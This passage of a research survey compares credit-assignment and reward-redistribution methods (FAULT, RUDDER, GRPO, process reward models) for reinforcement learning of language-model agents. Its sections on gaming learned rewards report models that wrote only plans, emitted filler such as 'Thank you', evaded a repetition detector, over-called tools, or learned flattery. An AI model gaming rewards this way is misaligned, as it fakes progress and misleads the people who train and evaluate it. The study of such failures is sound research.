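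A more practical test is whether the scores help rescue failed episodes. For 30 failures, each score was used to choose one of four turns to change. One set of replays was used to find the most successful alternative action at that turn, and a second set to measure its success rate. At turns chosen with the hindsight score, the alternative action's success rate was 8.54 points higher than that of repeating the original action. But it was only 3.33 points higher (interval −2.1 to 13.3) than when the same procedure was applied to a randomly chosen turn. Most of the measured benefit may therefore have come from trying several actions and keeping the best, not from choosing the right turn.

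Replay has an advantage over the other checks because researchers change the action and observe what happens. The results still depend on which alternatives they try and on the agent, which may waste a good action by playing badly afterwards. Replay is also impossible in tasks that can't be reset to an earlier state, such as a conversation with a real person.

### Asking a language model to find the mistake

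Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *My FAULT*, have the agent look for its own mistakes. After each episode, the agent lists its errors, with the type of error, the step and an exact quotation from that step. A program discards any entry whose quotation doesn't match. The method, FAULT, then estimates how strongly each type of error is associated with failure and uses this as the error's price. If $h_t$ is the total price of the errors at step $t$, and $P$ is the penalty for the whole episode, the step loses

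$$\delta_t=P\,\frac{h_t}{\sum_r h_r}.$$

To test the placement, Zhu and colleagues gave failed ALFWorld episodes to a separate language model, Qwen3.8-Max, which did not see the penalties. This judge marked the earliest step whose correction would most likely have turned the failure into a success. They then ranked the steps by the penalty each method had given them and calculated the mean reciprocal rank,

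$$\text{MRR}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_i}.$$

An episode scores 1 if the judge's step had the largest penalty, ½ if it had the second largest, and so on, with one step of error allowed. FAULT scored 0.494, compared with 0.266 for a random ranking and 0.303 for GiGPO, which compares the returns of different actions from the same state. Of 300 episodes, FAULT's largest penalty fell on exactly the judge's step in 82 and GiGPO's in 21. GiGPO's largest penalty typically came five steps too late.

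FAULT is clearly better than chance at finding the step the judge would choose, but its top choice was within one step of the judge's in only 34% of episodes. The judge isn't fully reliable either, since when it relabelled 48 episodes, its two answers were within one step of each other 75% of the time. Zhu and colleagues state that neither people nor replays verified the judge's labels.

The diagnosis and the judge may also share the same misconceptions. Both come from language models that read a record of the episode, and both may pick a step that looks foolish but didn't affect the outcome. Checking the quotation wouldn't reveal this, since a correct quotation can accompany a wrong explanation. Replaying the episodes with the marked step corrected would test the judge directly, and Zhang's results suggest roughly how many runs this would take.

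A program can find some errors without a judge, because ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" when a command has no effect. Compared with an even split of the penalty, FAULT gave these steps 3.67 times as much and GiGPO gave them 0.57 times as much. This is firmer evidence that FAULT finds useless actions, although a useless action isn't necessarily why the agent failed.

A 4-billion-parameter model trained with FAULT succeeded in 91.0% of unseen ALFWorld tasks, compared with 80.6% when trained with GiGPO from the same starting point. Better credit placement may have contributed to the difference, but FAULT also learns from groups of attempts that all fail, unlike GiGPO.

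### When misplaced credit changes what the agent learns

An agent doesn't need to know which steps of an episode mattered most. It needs to know which action is better at each step. Suppose the average credit for action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$C(s,a)=c(s)\,A(s,a)+b(s)+e(s,a),$$

where $A$ is the true advantage and $c(s)$ is positive. The term $b(s)$ is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Adding 5 points to every action in a hallway would make the hallway look like the most important part of the episode, and a comparison with replay or a judge would count this as a serious error. The agent would still learn the same behaviour. Zhang makes a similar point: useful learning doesn't require putting the steps in the right order.

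A small $c(s)$ weakens the signal and slows learning, as in the skill-and-luck example, where it was 0.75. Random errors that average to zero also only slow learning, because the agent needs more episodes to average them out. An agent that uses one network for all its decisions is more vulnerable to both problems, since improving its choices in one state can worsen them in another.

The lasting harm comes from $e(s,a)$, the part of the average error that differs between actions. If opening a door is better than turning back by 0.2 points, but the error in the credit favours turning back by 0.3, the agent learns to turn back. More episodes won't help if the model keeps making the same mistake. The same thing can happen when a regression gives A the credit that belongs to B, at least until the agent tries the combinations that would correct it.

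RUDDER's compensation can eventually correct such an error for an agent that counts all later rewards without discounting, but an agent that learns only from immediate rewards never connects the correction to the action.

FAULT limits the damage differently, by capping an episode's total penalty below the gap in reward between success and failure. Diagnoses alone therefore can't make a failure score higher than a success. But when all attempts at a task fail, only the diagnoses and a small penalty for invalid commands create differences in credit, so a mistaken diagnosis can push the agent in the wrong direction. The penalties shrink to almost nothing by the end of training, which gives the agent a chance to correct such errors by learning from real outcomes.

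## Can an agent game a learned redistribution?

A sceptic can object that a learned step reward is another proxy for what the designer wants, like the bonus that sent the simulated bicycle round in circles. A hand-made bonus is at least a short formula that someone can read and check, whereas a learned one is usually a neural network fitted to the episodes the agent has played. Nobody knows how the network will score behaviour unlike those episodes. Because training searches for high scores, the agent tends to end up with the behaviour that the network overrates most. A stronger agent is better at finding such behaviour, which makes the problem worse.

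The usual reply is that a learned reward, unlike a hand-made bonus, is fitted to the returns the agent earns. If the agent finds a behaviour that the model overrates, the predicted totals for its next episodes will exceed the actual returns, and the model can learn from the difference. Ren and colleagues rely on this correction, and Lin and colleagues claim that their learned reward can lead to a nearly optimal policy.

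The two sides disagree about whether an agent can game a learned redistribution by raising the learned step rewards without raising the original return. This depends first on whether the step rewards add up exactly to the original return.

### A theorem about proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders:

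$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

Two reward functions are unhackable if an agent that improves its expected total under one can never do worse under the other.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean three rooms, each worth 1 point of true reward. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although its true reward is 1 instead of 2. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot follows fixed plans, but it becomes hackable once the robot can choose at random. A robot that cleans only the attic earns 1 point under both rewards. One that cleans the attic and kitchen nine times in ten, and otherwise does nothing, averages 0.9 under the proxy but 1.8 under the true reward.

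This is an instance of a general theorem by Skalse and colleagues about non-trivial rewards, meaning those for which some policies get a higher expected total than others. If a set of policies includes all the small adjustments to some policy's action probabilities, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable on that set only if they rank all its policies in the same order. This holds even when the set is restricted to policies close to the best.

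A coin toss shows why the condition is so strict. Rescale the original and the learned reward so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1 under each, and suppose both rewards agree on which policies those are. Now take a policy that scores 0.4 under the original reward and 0.7 under the learned one. An agent could instead toss a weighted coin before each episode, following the best policy 55% of the time and the worst policy 45% of the time. It would score 0.55 under both rewards, which is better than the first policy under the original reward and worse under the learned one. The only way to rule out such a coin is for every policy to have the same rescaled score under both rewards, so that

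$$\hat J(\pi)=a\,J(\pi)+b,\qquad a>0 .$$

This argument uses only average totals, so it also covers step rewards that depend on the whole episode. For policies that can't make a random choice at the start of an episode, Skalse and colleagues need a longer proof, which assumes finitely many states and a reward that depends only on the current state and action.

Imperfect but safe proxies exist for finite sets of policies, such as the robot's fixed plans. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to that result and proves a similar impossibility theorem for learned simulators. An agent trained in an imperfect simulator can therefore prefer the wrong policy even if its reward is exact.

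### What the theorem means for redistribution

An exact redistribution preserves every policy's expected return, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The agent can still raise the reward for one step, but unless the return also rises, the rewards for other steps must fall by the same total amount. An agent that maximizes the expected total therefore gains nothing by gaming the redistribution, however inaccurate the predictor is.

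An agent can generally game an approximate redistribution. The error usually varies between policies, and unless it happens to fit the formula above, some pair of policies will be in the wrong order. This applies to regression on episode totals and to memory-based bonuses that nothing later cancels.

The theorem doesn't show how much harm this does. If no total is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, the agent loses at most $2\varepsilon$, however many policies are misranked. Skalse and colleagues concede that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend using them only to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

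*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict definition, under which reward hacking occurs only if the agent earns a lower true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving. The $2\varepsilon$ bound can then rule out hacking. If the best policy earns 10 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, an agent that finds the best policy for the learned reward earns at least 9, so it isn't hacking relative to any base policy that earns less than 9. But regression doesn't guarantee a limit on $\varepsilon$.

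Some reward errors do no harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies reward errors by how they affect the true reward during policy-gradient training, and finds that the effect depends on the starting policy and the updates as well as on the proxy reward. For instance, overrating a behaviour has no effect if the agent never tries it.

A good fit to past episodes is weak protection against gaming. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) measured the correlation between proxy and true rewards over 30 episodes at a time and found reward hacking even where the correlation was significantly positive.

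### A flawed score stays flawed

An agent can also do badly because the terminal reward was wrong, and redistribution inherits any such flaw. SCAR's guarantee, as Zhang (2025) states it in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, covers only the training reward, which comes from a reward model, and not what people actually prefer. If the reward model overrates flattery, an exact redistribution preserves the incentive to flatter and may help the language model learn to flatter sooner.

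A program that checks answers can have flaws too. In one experiment in *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a language model partly on whether its final answers were correct. At step 361, long and highly repetitive responses began to pass the check, and by step 365 training had collapsed. The team tried giving no reward to responses that a repetition detector caught, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed. Redistributing the result of the check couldn't have fixed this, because the repetitive responses earned the full return.

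Misplaced credit is a separate problem that can look like gaming even when every total is exact, so improving the totals can't fix it. An agent that learns only from immediate rewards will keep taking a useless action that the predictor overrates, even if later rewards correct the error.

### Language models that only planned

The best-documented cases of gaming a step reward come from process reward models, which score each step of reasoning. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, treats these scores as dividing up the final reward, but in practice they often don't sum to that reward.

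Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on a dataset in which people had judged each step of maths solutions. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 8,000 maths problems, using the process reward model's scores as the only reward. One response from training has three planning steps followed by six solution steps, several of them wrong. The table gives each step's score and its credit under two rules. One rule adds up the scores from that step onward. The other uses a smoothed minimum, which gives low scores the most weight.

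| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1, planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2, planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3, planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4, solution | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5, solution | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6, solution | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7, solution | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8, solution | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9, solution | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

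Summing makes the planning steps more likely and all the solution steps less likely. Stopping after the plan would have earned 2.71, more than the 2.54 for the whole response. The model learned to write only the thinking steps without solving the problem. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average score on five maths benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum. If $w$ is the step with the lowest score, the credit for step $t$ is

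$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w.\end{cases}$$

Extra high-scoring steps no longer help. In the table, every step now becomes less likely, and the first mistake, at step 5, is penalized the most. Training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the average benchmark score rose to 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from training on verified answers alone.

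This experiment is strong evidence against adding up unconstrained step scores, but much weaker evidence about reward redistribution. If a wrong answer has a return of 0, a conserved redistribution would have added a final correction of −2.54 to the response in the table. Stopping after the plan would also have earned 0, so the model would have gained nothing by stopping there. The sum was harmful because nothing tied it to the outcome. Conserved rewards are protected because they sum to the return, and taking their minimum instead would remove that protection.

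The minimum didn't stop gaming altogether. At about training step 270, the learned reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The same thing happened in every run that relied only on the process reward model. The language model had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. With a minimum, extra steps earn no credit and any bad step lowers the score, so a single harmless remark is safe.

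Using correct answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this and raised the average to 53.3%. The version with summed scores still collapsed at step 25 despite the same addition. A likely reason is that a long plan could earn several points from step scores, while a correct answer earned only one.

### Rising rewards and falling results

The clearest sign of gaming is a learned reward that keeps rising while the true return falls. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested for this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on competition maths with process reward scores alone. With one reward model, the score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With another, which scored each response by its worst step, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to answer every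 problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

The team also tested how much of the gain came from style when training used the reward model that ignored the worst step. They rephrased the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics, and the average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model scored 0.246, so rephrasing removed 43% of the gain. The problems were very hard for such a small model, so it may never have had much accuracy to gain. The experiment shows that the reward could rise without real progress, but not that the reward would have prevented progress on easier problems.

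*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) uses a setup closer to reward redistribution, because its step model learned to predict action values from the agent's own attempts. With a model trained on 10,000 attempts, the learned reward kept rising on validation data while the success rate peaked and then declined. An agent can therefore still game step rewards learned from real outcomes if those rewards don't have to add up to the actual outcome.

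Even keeping the real outcome in the reward may not be enough. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. They added a language-model judge's score for each turn to the advantage from the finished result:

$$A_{i,t}=A_i^{\text{out}}+\lambda A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}},\qquad \lambda=0.5 .$$

After update 30, the judge's scores kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The trained agent made 166 tool calls per task, compared with 52 for an agent trained on outcomes alone, and ran out of its allowance in 44.1% of attempts instead of 0.3%. It was still gathering evidence when it should have been delivering a trailer. Reducing $\lambda$ to zero between updates 20 and 30 cut the share of attempts that ran out to 6.2% and raised the overall score from 0.334 to 0.447, compared with 0.413 for the agent trained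 on outcomes alone.

None of these studies used a conserved redistribution, so they show what can happen when the learned rewards don't have to add up to the true return. Papers on redistribution itself usually report only the return and rarely plot the learned reward against it. Readers can tell from a falling return that something went wrong, but not whether the agent was gaming its reward. This makes RUDDER's low scores in Hero and Q*bert hard to interpret.

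### Frozen and retrained models

Retraining on fresh episodes can correct a gamed model, and in a simple case it's possible to say how many corrections it needs. Suppose the return is an exact sum of step rewards that depend only on the state and action. Let $d_k$ list how often each pair of state and action occurs in episode $k$, $r$ the true step rewards, and $\hat r$ estimates that match every past return exactly. If the counts $d$ for a new episode are a weighted sum of earlier ones, $d=\sum_k c_k d_k$, then

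$$d\cdot\hat r=\sum_k c_k\,(d_k\cdot\hat r)=\sum_k c_k\,G_k=\sum_k c_k\,(d_k\cdot r)=d\cdot r .$$

The model therefore predicts the new return correctly. It can be wrong only if the new episode contains a combination that the earlier episodes don't determine, and adding that episode to the data settles one more unknown. With 100 states and 4 actions there are 400 unknowns, so the model can make at most 400 wrong predictions before it predicts every return correctly.

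A frozen model whose data never include A followed by D can keep overrating that combination for as long as the agent chooses it. Retraining is also less reliable in practice than the simple case suggests, because returns are noisy and a neural network may forget one correction while learning another. And if the score isn't a sum of such step rewards, no amount of data will make the model fit it.

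Retraining is also better at correcting overrated behaviour than underrated behaviour. The agent seeks out behaviour the model overrates, and the resulting episodes expose the error. But it may never collect the episodes needed to correct an underrating, because it avoids that behaviour. Preventing gaming therefore doesn't guarantee a good policy without some exploration.

Reward redistribution is easier to retrain as the agent changes than a process reward model trained on human labels. Cheng and colleagues recommend retraining the process reward model together with the language model, but their model learned from human judgements of individual steps, which new responses lack. A return decomposition needs only the new episodes and their returns, which the agent collects anyway.

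Freezing the redistribution model is also less of a problem if the total reward is exact. RUDDER's compensation would keep the agent from gaining by gaming the redistribution even if nobody updated the predictor again, and so would potential-based shaping with fixed credit assignments, as in SECRET. RED and SCAR also preserve the total, but their total comes from a frozen reward model. New responses can correct that model only if people or an independent test evaluate them.

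### Where the designer's judgement returns

Learned redistribution means the designer no longer has to choose bonuses, but many other choices remain. The designer still decides how much of the state RUDDER's or SECRET's predictor receives, which demonstrations Align-RUDDER uses, and which baseline policy supplies the alternative actions for counterfactual credit.

With text, the designer also has to decide what counts as a step. In the earlier example of the review "not bad", "not" gets 1.5 and "bad" gets −0.5 if each word is a step. If the whole phrase is one step, it gets 1, and the negative credit for "bad" disappears. SCAR groups words into blocks to save computation, and the designer chooses how to form the blocks.

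Some methods, such as LaRe, use a language model for part of the judgement. LaRe's language model describes each step with a set of factors. If those factors leave out something important, the step rewards can't represent it.

These choices matter less when the total is exact, because a bad choice can slow learning but can't make a worse policy earn more. When the total is approximate, they help determine which errors the agent can exploit. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives some evidence of this. Language models learned to game both a supervised and an unsupervised reward model, but took substantially longer with the unsupervised one. Keeping the supervised training procedure but replacing its labels with the pattern the unsupervised model had learned eliminated the crudest gaming, which was giving empty or nonsensical answers. The labels therefore seem to have mattered more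 than the training procedure.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A fairly simple test would repeat the experiment by Cheng and colleagues but add a final reward that makes each response's total equal its verified result. Without discounting, the reward-to-go at any step would then be the final result minus the scores already given, and later steps can't change those scores. In theory, writing only a plan should no longer increase the total reward. If the language model still learned to write only a plan, the problem would lie in how the algorithm uses misplaced credit.

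Testing redistribution more generally would require a task with a known trap, such as a manoeuvre that looks good in early episodes but lowers the return when the agent uses it often. Researchers could vary whether the redistributed rewards sum exactly or approximately to the return, and whether the redistribution model is frozen or retrained, then compare these agents with ones that receive only the delayed reward. Training should continue well after the return peaks, because the process reward models often looked successful until then.

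On fresh episodes, the researchers would record the learned total, the original return and an independent measure of what the designer wanted. If the return rose while the independent measure fell, the terminal reward would be at fault. If the learned total rose while the return fell, the agent would be gaming the model. If the totals matched but the agent did worse than with the delayed reward, misplaced credit would be the likely cause. Researchers could check this by trying different actions from the same state and comparing the results. Zhang's survey proves that such comparisons can measure an action's effect under stated conditions, and warns that scores from judges and process reward models are only proxies until they have been checked this way.

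The two sides disagree most about the condition in which the model is retrained and its totals are approximate. The sceptic expects the agent to find a new error each time retraining removes one, so that the gap between learned total and return keeps reopening, while the defenders expect the gap to shrink with each round. The experiment should include agents of several sizes, because a small agent might miss errors that a larger one would exploit.

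## Does finer credit improve learning over plain even credit?

Even credit treats every step of an episode alike, so it needs no predictor or judge that the agent could learn to game. Its errors are random and shrink as the agent collects more episodes, whereas a model that always overrates the same action keeps pushing the agent towards it. IRCR, a form of even credit that rewards each step with its episode's return, did better than regression on some simulated robots. Finer credit has to speed up learning enough to justify adding a model and risking its errors.

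### Why even credit is right on average

For language models, the standard form of even credit is GRPO, which gives every token of an answer the same advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that this method distinguishes good answers from bad ones, but not good tokens from bad ones within an answer.

The update is still right on average. Let $q_i$ be the sum of $\nabla\log\pi$ over the tokens of answer $i$, $p$ the chance of a right answer, and $q_+$ and $q_-$ the averages of $q_i$ over right and wrong answers. The average over all answers is zero, so $p\,q_++(1-p)\,q_-=0$, and the gradient of the success rate is $\nabla p=p\,q_+$. If $K$ of the $G$ answers in a group are right, the expected update is

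$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i A_i q_i\,\Big|\,K\Big]=\frac{K(G-K)}{G\sigma}\,(q_+-q_-)=\frac{K(G-K)}{G\sigma\,p(1-p)}\,\nabla p .$$

The factor in front of $\nabla p$ is positive whenever the group contains both right and wrong answers. Even credit therefore pushes the model towards a higher success rate without requiring anyone to know which tokens mattered. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, the update is zero.

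The drawback is noise. Suppose an answer contains one decisive choice and $m$ irrelevant ones, each between two equally likely options, and that right answers count +1 and wrong answers −1. Every answer pushes the model towards the right decisive choice, so after $n$ answers these pushes add up to $n$. The pushes on an irrelevant choice go in random directions and add up to only about $\sqrt n$, but over all $m$ of them the noise has a length of about $\sqrt{mn}$. The ratio of signal to noise is

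$$\frac{n}{\sqrt{mn}}=\sqrt{\frac nm}.$$

With 100 irrelevant choices, the signal matches the noise after 100 answers, and with 10,000 it takes 10,000 answers. Perfect credit would give the irrelevant choices nothing, so it would not need these extra answers.

*Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) objects that even credit can reinforce wrong tokens along with the useful ones in a successful answer. These errors cancel out over many answers unless the wrong tokens help the answer pass the check. However, a real training run may be too short for them to cancel out.

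### What a fair comparison needs

Finer credit often requires generating extra text or running another model, so a fair comparison should give even credit the same total computation, with the difference spent on more training. Even credit also needs well-chosen settings. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, found that doubling the learning rate raised GRPO's accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on one small model. This was about the same gain as from the best alternative they tested, which selected prompts of suitable difficulty.

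Published baselines vary far more than that. On ALFWorld, the household-task benchmark, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured a 66.3% success rate for GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*. For the same model, *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes 72.8% from an earlier paper, while its own version of even credit reached 85.9%. Differences in training length, checkpoint selection and other settings can therefore be mistaken for a large gain from better credit.

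Researchers also need several training runs with different random seeds. On one model, Singh and colleagues saw a gain across six seeds that disappeared with eighteen new seeds.

Finally, a shuffled control keeps the same credit weights but assigns them to random steps. If the agent learns just as well, the placement of the credit wasn't responsible for the gain. Shuffling can itself hurt learning by adding noise, so the comparison also needs a baseline that spreads the same total credit evenly across steps.

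### Equal updates and equal computation

Singh and colleagues carried out 1,668 training runs on six small models. In their main form of finer credit, they cut each maths solution at five points and have the model finish it up to four times from each cut. They use the share of correct endings to estimate the chance of success at that point, and each segment's credit is the change in that estimate from its start to its end. RUDDER assigns credit by the same rule, but its estimates come from a trained predictor instead of sampling.

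With four continuations per cut, this credit led GRPO by 1.5 points after the same number of updates. But the continuations used 91% of all generated tokens, so a budget of 12.25 million tokens paid for 50 updates instead of GRPO's 584. The table shows the difference in accuracy from GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with 12 seeds for the sampled credit and 24 for the predictors:

| Source of credit | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
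|---|---:|---:|
| Four continuations per cut | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| Two continuations | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| One continuation | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Learned predictor, change in predicted success | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Learned predictor used as a baseline | +0.7 | −0.7 |

Singh and colleagues estimated that each update with four continuations was 1.56 times as efficient as GRPO's, accounting for both its direction and its noise. But only 9% of the tokens went into the solutions themselves, so the efficiency per token was about $1.56\times0.09=0.14$ of GRPO's, which explains most of the loss.

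The learned predictors avoid the extra computation of sampling but still brought almost no gain, so that computation can't be the whole problem. In a separate study with equal numbers of updates, adding the sampled credit with a small weight made a difference of at most 3 points. A large weight lowered accuracy by 12.4 points, even though the updates still pointed in nearly the right direction, according to an independent estimate. Singh and colleagues suggest that training over-optimized the credit.

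These are strong results against sampled credit on short maths problems. They are weaker evidence about long tasks, because no solution was longer than 768 tokens. The main experiments limited answers to 380 tokens, which at first cut off 73% of them, so part of what every model learned was to finish within the limit.

### Credit that misses necessary steps

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, tested where to put the credit in τ²-bench, where an agent handles customer requests such as exchanging an order. A program scores the final state of the shop's database. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model for a single update on the same batch of attempts, changing only the reward or the way they divided it. The average scores on new tasks, over five seeds (four for random turns), were:

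| Training signal | Score |
|---|---:|
| No training | 0.522 |
| Right-or-wrong final score | 0.484 |
| Partial final score, even credit | 0.563 |
| Partial score, credit on turns that changed the database correctly | 0.510 |
| Partial score, same credit on random turns | 0.513 |

The partial score helped because it contained more information about the outcome, not because of where the credit was placed. Concentrating the credit on some turns cancelled the gain, and the results were similar whether those turns showed visible progress or were chosen at random.

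The reason is that 98% of attempts showed progress at only one turn, when the agent changed the database. Before that, it had to look up the customer, order and replacement product. A successful attempt needed five to eight calls, and most of them got no credit. In a simulated version of the problem, concentrated credit beat even credit only when the checker could verify about 80% of the necessary steps. Zhou and colleagues estimate that share at around 15% for τ²-bench.

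In the main experiment, even credit gave each turn the full advantage, while concentrated credit divided one advantage among the turns. A limit on the size of the update offset much of this difference. A later test with 20 seeds on BFCL, a benchmark of software-tool tasks, kept the total credit equal. Putting all the credit on one turn lowered the success rate by 4.8 points compared with an even split, and the gap closed as the credit covered more of the tool calls. Rescaling alone, by giving every turn the full advantage instead of an equal share, added another 3.3 points.

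The concentrated credit in these tests was crude. A good return predictor would raise its estimate of success when the right order is found, and so would credit the lookup. The crude signal still did as well as even credit when Zhou and colleagues used it as a reward-to-go, which credits each turn with all later progress. Their results therefore count against credit that omits necessary steps, not against accurate credit, and they cover only the first training update.

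Lafuente-Mercado (2026), in *ARCA*, found a related problem with token weights under LoRA, a common method that freezes a model and trains a small add-on. One can give more credit to tokens that were surprising, reduced the model's uncertainty or became more or less likely during training. Under LoRA, Lafuente-Mercado argues, these signals no longer show where the training is acting. The share of tokens that effectively receive credit is

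$$\frac{1}{T\sum_t w_t^2},$$

where the weights $w_t$ of the $T$ tokens add up to 1. This was only 5% to 7% for the three signals. ARCA weights each token by how much the add-on changes the model's internal state, which raised the share to 33%.

All the methods had the same total weight, so the test separates the effect of where credit is placed from the effect of rescaling it. The model trained with even credit solved 62.0% of 200 maths problems, compared with 59.0% for ARCA and between 52.0% and 60.0% for the other three methods. With four tries per problem, the uncertainty signal scored highest, at 70.0%, against 67.5% for even credit. Each figure comes from one training run and has a sampling error of over 3 points, so most of the gaps could be due to chance.

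### Gains on longer agent tasks

The best evidence for finer credit comes from Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*. Their agent answers difficult questions by searching a collection of documents, often over about 40 turns. When its context fills up, it writes a summary and cites the earlier turns that contained important evidence. Cited turns get extra credit in successful attempts, unless failed attempts cite similar turns too. Turns that only failed attempts cite repeatedly get a stronger penalty. The accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus was:

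| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---:|---:|
| GRPO | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| SUPO (summaries with even credit) | 32.1% | 36.9% |
| Self-Credit with random citations | 32.5% | 38.6% |
| Self-Credit applied to all turns | 27.7% | 42.2% |
| Self-Credit without the repeated-failure penalty | 26.5% | 34.9% |
| Self-Credit | 40.6% | 47.0% |

The summaries account for about 4 points of the gain over GRPO. Adding random citations helped little, while adding the agent's own citations gained about 8 more points, so the placement of credit seems to matter. The test set has only 83 questions, however, so 8 points is about seven questions. The penalty matters just as much. Without it, the smaller model searched too much and failed to commit to an answer, so the penalty also acts as regularization.

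The granularity paper's method, GACA, mixes even credit with GiGPO's comparison of actions taken from the same state. It gives the comparison more weight when the agent's response was unusual for that episode. On ALFWorld, even credit alone reached 85.9% and the comparison alone reached 84.6%. A fixed half-and-half mixture reached 93.1% and GACA reached 96.9%, so most of the improvement came from combining the two signals.

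Shuffling GACA's weights within each episode lowered success to 88.5%, below the 92.4% from a fixed mixture with nearly the same average weight, so the shuffling itself reduced success. GACA's 3.8-point gain over the best fixed mixture is therefore a fairer estimate of what adaptive placement added than the drop from shuffling. That estimate is still uncertain because the reported variation comes from evaluating one trained model three times, not from repeated training.

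Fan and colleagues report much larger gains with DM-PRM. After each episode, an outside model estimates the probability that each step made progress, and DM-PRM adds the standardized estimates to the advantage. Over three training runs on ALFWorld, this raised GRPO's success rate from 66.3% to 90.0%, compared with 86.3% for GiGPO. On WebShop, the simulated online shop, GRPO's success rate rose from 59.1% to 72.2%. Scoring the steps took less than 2% of training time.

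The outside model adds its own knowledge of what counts as progress, so this result doesn't show that dividing the same reward more finely is enough, despite the paper's title. The model does this even in groups where every attempt fails, from which GRPO learns nothing about the task. In the first round of training, these made up 9 of the 16 groups on ALFWorld and 14 of 16 on WebShop. Fan and colleagues also acknowledge that the added credit can change what the agent optimizes. In an early version for WebShop, searching scored well and buying scored badly, so the agent learned to browse more and buy less. They corrected this by comparing each step only with others of the same kind.

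When a simple rule against useless or repeated actions replaced the outside model, the agent reached only 11.4% on ALFWorld, compared with 37.1% for GRPO and 72.1% for DM-PRM. These were single runs stopped after 60 rounds. The agent had learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule without helping with the task.

Hindsight methods such as HCAPO also report gains on these benchmarks, though GiGPO achieves most of those gains without hindsight. In the ALFWorld replay study, Zhang trained a model for six updates with and without hindsight information. The two versions solved 70 and 72 of 128 tasks, down from 77 before training. Only 7 of the 96 groups in the hindsight run had rewards that differed within the group, so the test was too weak to show whether hindsight helps.

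### When finer credit should matter most

Finer credit should help most when episodes are long and few of their steps matter, because the noise from even credit grows with the number of irrelevant steps. It should also help when unrelated events change the return, such as collecting apples in the key-to-door task.

The results fit this pattern fairly well. The maths solutions were short and had no unrelated rewards, and finer credit didn't help enough to be worthwhile. In the τ²-bench tasks, most of the chain was necessary, and plain even credit worked better. Finer credit helped on ALFWorld, with up to 50 steps, and on long searches. RUDDER likewise beat PPO by wide margins in the four Atari games chosen for their delayed rewards, but only narrowly overall.

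However, episode length may not be the cause, because the studies also differ in where the credit comes from. DM-PRM gained 13 points on WebShop, where episodes usually last at most 15 steps, so outside knowledge is a more likely explanation for the gain than a long delay.

A decisive experiment would vary the number of irrelevant steps and the amount of unrelated reward in a task. It would train the same model with tuned even credit, finer credit and shuffled credit, keeping the total weight, tokens and training time equal. A fourth version would use the best credit that replaying each step can provide. The tokens and time used for replays wouldn't count, since this version would only show how much perfect credit placement could achieve. If a method uses an outside judge, the even-credit agent should receive the judge's average score for each episode, so that both have the same information.

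The differences between paired runs in the prompt-selection experiments suggest that detecting a gain of 1 point would take 15 to 20 seeds per condition. If finer credit beat shuffled credit but not even credit, the placement of credit would be informative but not worth the extra effort. If the replay version didn't beat even credit on the longest tasks either, better credit models would be unlikely to help. The case for finer credit would be strongest if its lead over even credit grew as the researchers added irrelevant steps.
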